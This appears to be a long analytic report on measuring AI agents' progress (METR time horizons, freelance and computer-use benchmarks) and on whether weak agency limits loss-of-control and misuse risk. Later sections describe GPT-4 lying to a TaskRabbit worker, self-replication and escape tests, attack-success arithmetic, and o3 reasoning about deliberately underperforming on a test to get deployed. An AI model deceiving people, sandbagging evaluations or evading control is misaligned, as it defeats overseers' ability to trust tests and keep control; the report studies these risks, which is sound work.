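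They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but stays close to METR's straight line outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Their version also predicted results better than METR's on tasks left out of the fit, so the flat stretch is unlikely to come from overfitting. It could still be a peculiarity of these 228 tasks. For 29% of them, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement.

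The flat stretch matters for the history of the trend because the best models crossed it in about a year. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour 11 months later. That is a doubling every 2.8 months, but some of that speed probably reflects the flat stretch rather than unusually fast progress, which may partly explain why fits that begin in 2024 are so steep. The flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to more than five during 2025, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

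Their analysis also casts doubt on some of the 80% horizons. METR fits a separate β for each model. A version with one β for all models, which METR had also tried, predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The 14-fold gap between the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore probably partly noise.

A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the measurements of how long people take to complete each task. METR treats these times as exact, although they may come from a few successful attempts or from someone's estimate. Including this uncertainty throughout the calculation made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

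The horizons themselves moved much more. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because people who fail a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12 hours.

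Such an error has little effect on the doubling time because it affects all the models alike. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, a rise from one hour to five becomes a rise from 2.3 hours to 11.5, which is still a factor of five. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. Without more data from METR, nobody outside can check this. Estimated times could cause a similar distortion in either direction, since most of the longest tasks have them. The evidence for a doubling time of about four months is therefore good up to a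 horizon of several hours and weaker beyond that. (How far the trend can be projected is another matter, since *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds four growth curves that fit the past equally well and then diverge.)

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of changing tasks by using a fixed set of projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 jobs that freelancers had done for pay, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analyses. The median job had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work.

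People grade the results, because no program can reliably tell whether an animation is good enough to sell. They compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. About half of the year's gain came from a single new model, so the top score alone makes agents' progress look steadier than it was.

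A percentage can't keep doubling, so this rise is hard to compare directly with METR's trend, but the formula for METR's curve allows a rough comparison. With a β of 0.86, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a score of 2.5% would have grown to about 17% in the year or so between the two results. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better, and Claude Fable 5.2 did much better. Progress on freelance projects has therefore been at least as fast as on METR's tasks, although some of it was probably easy to achieve. Many early attempts failed because files were missing or corrupt, and developers can fix such failures without making an agent any better at animation.

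However, agents score lower on the Remote Labor Index than the same curve predicts. A model with a 27-hour horizon should pass about two-thirds of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, well above the best score on the index. Some of the difference may come from comparing different models, or from graders who hold the work to a professional's standard instead of a fixed pass mark. But METR's own results on messiness also give reason to expect a gap, because a client's brief leaves far more unspecified than a programming task with automatic tests.

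## Will the pace hold, and will it spread beyond software?

Automatic tests let developers train agents as well as score them, which is probably the main reason agents got good at software first. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug 64 times and passes the tests eight times. The developer then has eight examples of what works and 56 of what doesn't, without anyone reading the code, and can repeat the process with thousands of other bugs.

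Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Booking a family holiday is also hard to train for this way, because an agent can't practise by buying dozens of sets of plane tickets, and the family won't know whether they like the hotel until they stay there.

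Ease of checking also matters within software. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) describes agents that completed projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. The agents were significantly weaker when the work called for strategic judgement. In a test called MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and they can now do this for programs that would take a person weeks. The task is long, but the original program defines what the copy should do.

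### Can errands become training tasks?

Developers can make errands more like coding tasks by copying the websites and simulating the people involved. Tests such as OSWorld 2.0 and τ-bench already do much of this. A January 2026 note for METR points out that anything a program can grade can also be a training task. On a copied airline site, an agent could book ten thousand trips in a day, and a program could check every name, date and price.

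This should work well for forms, price comparisons and refunds, but less well for preferences. A simulated parent has only the preferences the developer wrote down, while a real parent may not know what a nonstop flight is worth to them until they see the price. Flawed graders also do more damage in training than in testing. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, so training on those tasks would have rewarded agents for doing nothing.

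If no program can grade the work, developers can use another AI model as the judge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) leaves open how well this would work. If AI judges can give useful feedback on messier tasks, agents' advantage on checkable work is less likely to last. In ShellBench and Odysseys, AI judges agreed with people on about nine in ten decisions, but the judges worked from lists of specific requirements.

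### Growth in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktops | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
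| Self-driving | not comparable | about 20 months |

The estimate for computer use has held up well. A horizon 50 times shorter than those in the first row would have been one to four minutes in March 2025. By November 2026 the best agents were probably completing around half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which typically take a person 1.6 hours. That is 4.6 to 6.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every three to four and a half months. This calculation is rough because it compares different tests and uses a typical task length instead of a fitted horizon, but it suggests that agents have improved at computer work about as fast as at programming.

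Time horizons still differ greatly across domains. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its software horizon was about two hours.

Programs can grade nearly all the tasks in these benchmarks, so the similar growth rates show progress spreading from code to other checkable work. They give little evidence about work that is hard to check. METR notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make overall progress look faster than it is.

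### When people judge the whole job

Agents do much worse when people judge whether their work is ready to use. In the *Research Update*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewers read 15 of the submissions and found none usable without changes. Even the four that passed all the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the time the original job took.

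In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 submissions by agents without telling them whether a person or an AI model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, so METR adjusted the agents' results for this strictness. After the adjustment, about half of the agents' submissions that passed the automatic tests would still have failed review.

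The study also found that agents' yearly improvement was 9.6 percentage points slower when judged by the maintainers' standard. This is weak evidence, since the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. METR doesn't consider the failures a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so a current agent might do considerably better.

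### Work that needs judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that are hard to score automatically. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests they may be poor judges when used to score work during training, at least for work that depends on the quality of an argument.

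Models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably reach that bar without being useful to METR. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

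Results from inside AI companies are uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Inference code is software whose speed a program can measure, so ease of checking can't fully explain what agents do well.

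*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such in-house data to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons are far too high. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

But Naam's 26.7 hours comes from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own tests. METR's longest 50% horizon is 27 hours, and its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. That is still 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure. Familiarity with the work may explain much of the remaining gap, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on METR's code. If OpenAI's researchers based task lengths on their own speed, the same agent would have a much shorter horizon at OpenAI than at METR.

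Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious challenge, because a difference in familiarity would affect the horizon's level but not its growth. Still, the finding covers only four months at one company.

### The case against the METR graph

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Naam and argues that METR's results support no meaningful conclusions. He complains, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic because a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, no other agents are involved, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. He is right that this half is better evidence about real jobs. But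 models improved at a similar rate on both halves, so focusing on the messier half would have lowered the reported time horizons without changing the trend much.

Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks in METR's largest group might have leaked into training data, and that about a third have public solutions. Some models may therefore have memorized answers instead of working them out. But memorization is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because scores have also risen fast on newer tests such as OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index.

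He mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR recruited the people it timed mostly through its staff's professional contacts, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. These people were also new to the work, a limitation METR acknowledges.

METR and its defenders reply that such errors lengthen every horizon by the same factor, so they don't change the doubling time. Witkin answers that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, so METR has overstated the lengths of long tasks by more, and true growth is slower. METR counters in its January note that the longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even this kind of error would matter little.

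The arithmetic mostly supports METR on the long-run trend. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were exaggerated ten times more than those of the shortest, about ten doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine. The recent trend is more sensitive to exaggeration because the rise from one hour to 27 is only 4.75 doublings. If the exaggeration doubled over that range, a simple count would give one doubling every 5.3 months instead of every 4.2.

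Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler has since included it, and the doubling time barely changed. A commenter on Witkin's essay suggested asking how much the graph should change people's views, instead of whether it can be defended. That seems like the better question. Although the graph is good evidence of fast growth on checkable tasks, it is poor evidence of when an agent could replace a particular employee.

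### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend and raised the result a little in case growth had sped up. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

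METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her first forecast and far below her second. The comparison is a little unfair to the second forecast, because she was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, and the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length. METR's figure also covers only public models. Even so, her forecast seems to have been more accurate when she followed the trend than when she revised it largely because of one very uncertain measurement.

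Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that progress had been only "somewhat faster than the historical rate". GPT-5's horizon was then about 2.3 hours. No model METR measured reached eight hours that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026, about six months after the date he had considered. His view of the pace now looks slightly too cautious, because METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

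Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The prediction was at least a year early for most work. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could do only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Even in software, a METR trial of tools from early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. But by September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

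Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, predicted roughly the opposite in October 2025. He said it would take about a decade before agents could work like an employee or an intern, so it is too early to judge his forecast. If he had meant only well-defined jobs, he would already look too pessimistic, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index passed 40% about a year after he made the prediction. But agents don't yet meet the higher standard of an employee who learns on the job and needs little checking.

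AI companies' own targets are harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it met the goal, based on its own measurements. Two months later it reported the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. These claims can both be true because OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate, though an employer would expect a higher rate from a human intern.

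Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast that Anthropic gave the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, which is a few months away. METR's judgement tasks count against the forecast, but they cover too few disciplines to settle it.

### Why progress could slow down or speed up

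In its paper, METR originally projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is 2.6 doublings from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. Agents would get there around September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about the middle of 2028 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

Toby Ord gave two reasons in 2025 to expect slower growth. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it began as a small part of the cost of training. Once it is a large part, another tenfold increase requires enormous spending on chips. A model also learns less from longer tasks for the same computation, because an attempt that takes hours may end in a single pass or fail, just like one that takes a minute. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, so 64 practice attempts at one task would cost about $4,600.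 A developer would pay less than its customers, but it would need thousands of such tasks. Greenblatt's observation that the large increase in reinforcement learning before August 2025 had produced only a modest gain in speed fits this view.

Developers can reduce the second problem by scoring intermediate checkpoints. An expense-claim task with 27 checkpoints gives up to 27 pieces of feedback per attempt, though someone has to write each checkpoint.

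The main reason to expect faster growth is that agents now help to build their successors. OpenAI says its agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In a small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training a model. The participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

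A script's running time is among the quickest research results to check, so the experiment probably overstates how much the newer model helps with research as a whole. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from growing as fast as the volume of code and experiments. Its staff still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. If choosing good research directions remains hard to train, agents could run many more experiments without finding much better ideas.

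Cotra suggests that growth could also speed up because a month-long software project usually divides into smaller jobs. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

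According to METR's January note, growth in the horizon should eventually accelerate in any case, because an AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Nobody knows when the acceleration would begin or how strong it would be. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about how much easier each doubling is than the last moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

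## Why would weak agency limit the risk from AI?

An AI agent that can't reliably complete an expense claim across a few applications seems unlikely to escape its developer and survive on its own. This intuition underlies the inability argument, according to which a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. The argument applies most directly to loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The full argument is as follows.

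1. To cause a serious loss of control, an AI system would have to carry out long plans, recover from setbacks, and get hold of money, accounts and computers.
2. Current systems often fail at much simpler chains of action, such as arranging a trip.
3. A system that often fails at the simpler chains can't succeed at the harder ones.
4. Therefore, current systems can't yet cause a serious loss of control.

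People who make this argument tend to leave out the third premise, which is the easiest to doubt because agents' abilities are uneven. An agent trying to stay out of its developer's reach would probably work through code and command lines, where agents are strongest, and might never need skills such as closing a pop-up on a travel site. Failed errands are still evidence of weaknesses that would matter in both settings, such as losing track of a plan over hundreds of steps.

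### Planning a trip as a model of dangerous planning

The emphasis on long plans comes from accounts of why an AI system might seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at something that brings real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They engage in agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, so they can work out what would happen if, for example, they had more computers or people tried to switch them off.

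One of Carlsmith's examples of agentic planning is a trip from New York to San Francisco. The traveller has a goal, predicts where different actions would lead, and picks the ones that lead to San Francisco. An AI system that plans like this and understands its situation may have a reason to gain power, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system that doesn't plan can still do damage, but it won't work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith compares this to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

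In 2021, he estimated about a 5% chance that such systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A year later, he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

The inability argument reverses Carlsmith's conditions: a system that can't plan well enough can't seek power effectively. But Carlsmith sets a low bar for planning. He counts some self-driving cars and the game-playing program MuZero as agentic planners, so an agent that books half its trips correctly would surely qualify. The argument therefore has to rest on how badly current agents plan. Carlsmith also warns that people have often been wrong to infer that AI needs an ability for a task because humans use it for that task, which is a reason to be cautious about the first premise too.

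### Could a model survive on its own in 2023?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of the model could make money, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), these versions were ineffective at all three.

In one famous episode from the tests, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie, but people had done much of the planning. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone.

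Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, published fuller tests of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. They were interested in what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability can earn money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than this, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's login with a phishing email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.)

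The agents completed nine of 48 runs, and all nine were on four easy tasks, such as making a phone call or looking up a fact on Wikipedia. In one phishing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target, and built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. It then tried to rent web hosting, but a security check stopped it at one provider and it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page at another. Another agent was asked to make sure its own program always restarted after a failure. It issued a command that would have shut the program down if the program had been running on that machine.

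These tests support the inability argument better than failed errands do. A self-sustaining agent should be able to do nearly all the tasks Kinniment and colleagues picked, so failing most of them is good evidence that an agent can't sustain itself. The researchers concluded that the four agents were "far from capable" of doing so.

They also warned that the results put no limit on what later models could do, or even the same models with better harnesses or further training. The warning was justified. The best public models now have a time horizon about 400 times as long as GPT-4's (though METR measured the two on different tasks), so the 2023 results have little bearing on current agents.

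A later paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports success at part of the problem, in tests where a system had to copy itself onto another machine and run there. But a copy outside its developer's control would also have to pay for its computers and keep people from switching them off.

### Safety cases built on inability

Developers can use the same reasoning to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected that the first safety cases for advanced AI would probably rely on inability. A developer would set capability thresholds, show that the model doesn't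 cross any of them, and conclude that it is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyberattacks.

If a model can't carry out an attack, the developer doesn't have to predict whether it would try or whether a user could persuade it to. But this argument holds only while the model lacks the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that if progress continues, models will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will then have to argue that the dangerous abilities won't lead to unacceptable harm. A new harness can also make an old model more capable, so the developer may have to redo the safety case even if the model hasn't changed.

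### The verdict of February 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, supports the inability argument. It drew on advice from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

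Their reasons closely match the first two premises. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they had copied themselves to new servers only in laboratory tests. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues give planning and booking travel as an example of a task AI agents still can't do.

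Some of this evidence was already old. A chart of results on self-replication tasks covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Agents have also improved a lot since February, and at least one has bought a real plane ticket. They still fail many long tasks, so the verdict may still be right. But the gap between what agents can do and what loss of control would require is probably much smaller than when the experts described it.

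The verdict also covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to direct them. Bengio and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system undermining it. Weak agency gives less protection against the passive kind, because people can defer to a system that only gives advice.

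### When a person supplies the agency

The inability argument is much weaker for misuse, which is harm that people do using an AI system. The person can make the plan, notice when it goes wrong, open the bank account and solve the CAPTCHA. The system only has to help with the steps the person finds slow or difficult.

GPT-4 could barely act on its own, but it still gave people real help with dangerous tasks. As an independent phishing agent, it researched the wrong person, and security experts working for OpenAI also found it poor at identifying targets. But according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it wrote realistic phishing messages when an expert supplied background on the target. It also sometimes saved several hours of research on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though its answers were often vague or wrong, and a would-be attacker would still have needed materials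 and equipment.

Weak agency mainly limits the scale of misuse. Suppose an attacker has a fixed number of working hours and an AI system takes over a share *a* of the work on each attack. The attacker can then carry out 1/(1 − *a*) times as many attacks. If the system does half the work, the number doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Automating the last few steps that need a person therefore adds far more attacks than automating the first few, at least while there are plenty of targets. When an agent needs less help, attackers who wouldn't know how to provide that help can also use it.

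Some forms of misuse require very little agency from the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model that can't book a flight could still provide enough knowledge and explanation to help them.

### What if an attacker can try a thousand times?

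An agent with a 1% success rate would be useless for expense claims, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Ordinary tests can't rule out very low success rates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o scored 0% on tests of autonomous replication over 100 trials, although it completed some substeps. If the trials were independent and equally hard, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, or around 30 successes in a thousand tries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

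Repetition helps even more when the attacker can save partial progress. Suppose an attack has five stages and the agent succeeds at each 20% of the time. It completes all five in one run only 0.03% of the time, so a thousand full runs give a 27% chance of at least one success. But if the attacker keeps the result of each successful stage and repeats only the failed ones, the attack takes an average of 25 attempts at individual stages.

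The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because real attempts aren't independent. Agents often fail at a task for the same reason every time, so a thousand attempts on one well-defended target may all stop at the same point. An attacker who tries a thousand different targets is more likely to find one that the agent can handle. Cost is a weaker barrier, since at prices from current tests, a thousand attempts would cost from about $800 for short office tasks to $72,000 for long ones.

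Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, the chance of succeeding before being caught is only about 1%. If defenders catch only 1% of failures, that chance rises to about 9%. The objection is therefore strong for phishing, where a failed email has almost no consequences for the attacker, and weaker for an agent trying to escape from a company that watches it closely. The inability argument therefore depends on good monitoring as well as on what the agent can't do.

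### Unable, or only blocked?

Agents may fail at errands because airlines, websites and banks keep them out. If such barriers explain most of the failures, the failures are weak evidence about the agents' abilities. The barriers may also stop only agents that follow the rules, so one that ignored United's terms or used a stolen login could get further.

Agents still show real weaknesses in tests such as OSWorld 2.0 that remove the barriers. In the 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues supplied the necessary accounts for most tasks and overrode the models' refusals, but the agents completed fewer than a fifth of the runs.

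The barriers also support the inability argument. An AI system trying to survive on its own would need accounts, money and computers, and many providers check their customers' identities. For loss of control, it may not matter much whether an agent fails because it lacks skill or because it can't prove its identity. But this protection depends on websites and banks, so it could disappear without any improvement in the models. A human accomplice could pass the checks, and companies are already building payment systems that let approved agents through.

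### How much warning would there be?

Even if weak agency limits the risk from AI today, it may not do so for long. METR estimates that the best models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In July, a scientific panel advising the United Nations estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, Allwork.Space reports.

Suppose, for illustration, that escaping human control for good would take a project of 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Going from 27 hours to 1,000 takes 5.2 doublings, which is 19 months at METR's recent pace and about three years at the older pace of seven months per doubling. A project ten times as long would add only another year at the faster pace, so even a large mistake about how much ability is needed would make little difference to the timing.

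These dates are probably too early, because a 50% chance of success on tidy, checkable tasks is far from reliable success when people are trying to stop the agent. Developers can also repeat their tests. If they test every six months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold between tests, so a safety case should require a model to fall short of the threshold by more than that. With such a margin, an inability argument can hold until the next test is due, although nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies.

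Having little warning would matter less if developers had another safety argument ready. According to Rudaw, the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The United Nations (2026) also warned in a press release that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. In September, the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* added that stopping OpenAI's misbehaving agents this year doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

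### Could a model fail on purpose?

A model might score below its ability on a test. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues also describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 noted in its reasoning that the task might be a test and raised the idea of deliberately doing badly so that OpenAI would deploy it. Models now regularly recognise tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it once was.

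Deliberate failure is unlikely to explain why agents do badly at errands. Developers train agents hard to succeed at such tasks and lose customers when the agents fail. The failures also look like ordinary incompetence, and models from competing developers fail in similar ways. A model that failed on purpose would have more reason to do so in tests of hacking or self-replication, where a high score might lead to restrictions.

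A model's results on harmless tasks can help check its results on dangerous ones. If a model manages long software projects and complicated bookings but fails a hacking test that seems to need the same skills, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. It isn't proof of deception, because models' abilities are uneven and safety training can make a model refuse part of the work.

Models can also underperform unintentionally. A weak harness, a low effort setting or too few steps can hide a model's abilities. Kinniment and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 on tasks related to surviving alone. The version that OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless completed a few more of them, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for those tasks. Testers who want to show that a model can't do a task therefore have to try hard to make it succeed.

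### Keeping AI non-agentic on purpose

If weak agency makes AI safer, developers could try to preserve it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the February assessment, and other researchers have proposed building advanced AI that is non-agentic by design. Their proposal would separate prediction from the pursuit of goals. Such a system could estimate the likely effects of an action, but it would have no aim of its own that its answers could serve. It could also help oversee agents. For example, it could estimate the chance that an agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and the harness could block the action if that chance was too high.

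The main reply is economic. Carlsmith argues that planning is useful for much of what people want from AI, such as running experiments or creating and selling products. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about the route. A company whose system only gives advice would have to pay people to act on it, and those people would become the slow part of the process as the systems got faster.

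A non-agentic system might become agentic. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third judges whether they are legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they pursue the company's goals, though none does so alone. Harnesses already turn models that only write text into agents in much the same way. Carlsmith also thinks planning could develop inside a system trained only to predict, and its developers might not be able to tell.

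In 2021, Carlsmith acknowledged that many valuable tasks, such as translation, may need no planning, and that fear of the risks might push developers towards other kinds of system. He said it would be a substantial comfort if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. The market has since moved towards agents, at least in software. Customers have shown much less interest in agents for errands, so the pressure to build agents is strongest in software, which is also the work that would most help an AI system if it escaped control.

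Relying on every developer to refuse to build agents looks unrealistic without regulation. Using a non-agentic system to check agents' actions is more promising, because a company could do this and still sell agents. The checker would have to recognise a harmful plan spread over hundreds of innocent-looking steps. It would also slow the agent down, so companies might be tempted to use it less than they should.

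## Which agentic abilities would change the threat picture?

Five abilities would make AI agents much more dangerous: running a whole cyber intrusion, surviving without a developer, doing AI research with little human help, pursuing an aim for weeks without anyone noticing, and guiding an unskilled person through a long dangerous project. Agents are much closer to some of these than to others. GPT-6 Astra can break into a fairly well-protected test network without human help, even though it fails more than a third of the everyday tasks in ShellBench.

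### Running a cyber intrusion from start to finish

An intruder usually has to get into a network, gain wider access, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable, such as customer records or the systems that run a factory. This can take skilled people days or weeks. If an agent could do all of it, human labour would no longer limit the number of attacks.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that agents couldn't yet reliably carry out a whole cyberattack on their own. AI could help with separate steps, such as finding a weakness or writing malicious code. But in whole attacks, agents failed in much the same ways as in long office tasks, according to a summary by TechInformed. Nobody had reported an attack that an AI system carried out entirely alone.

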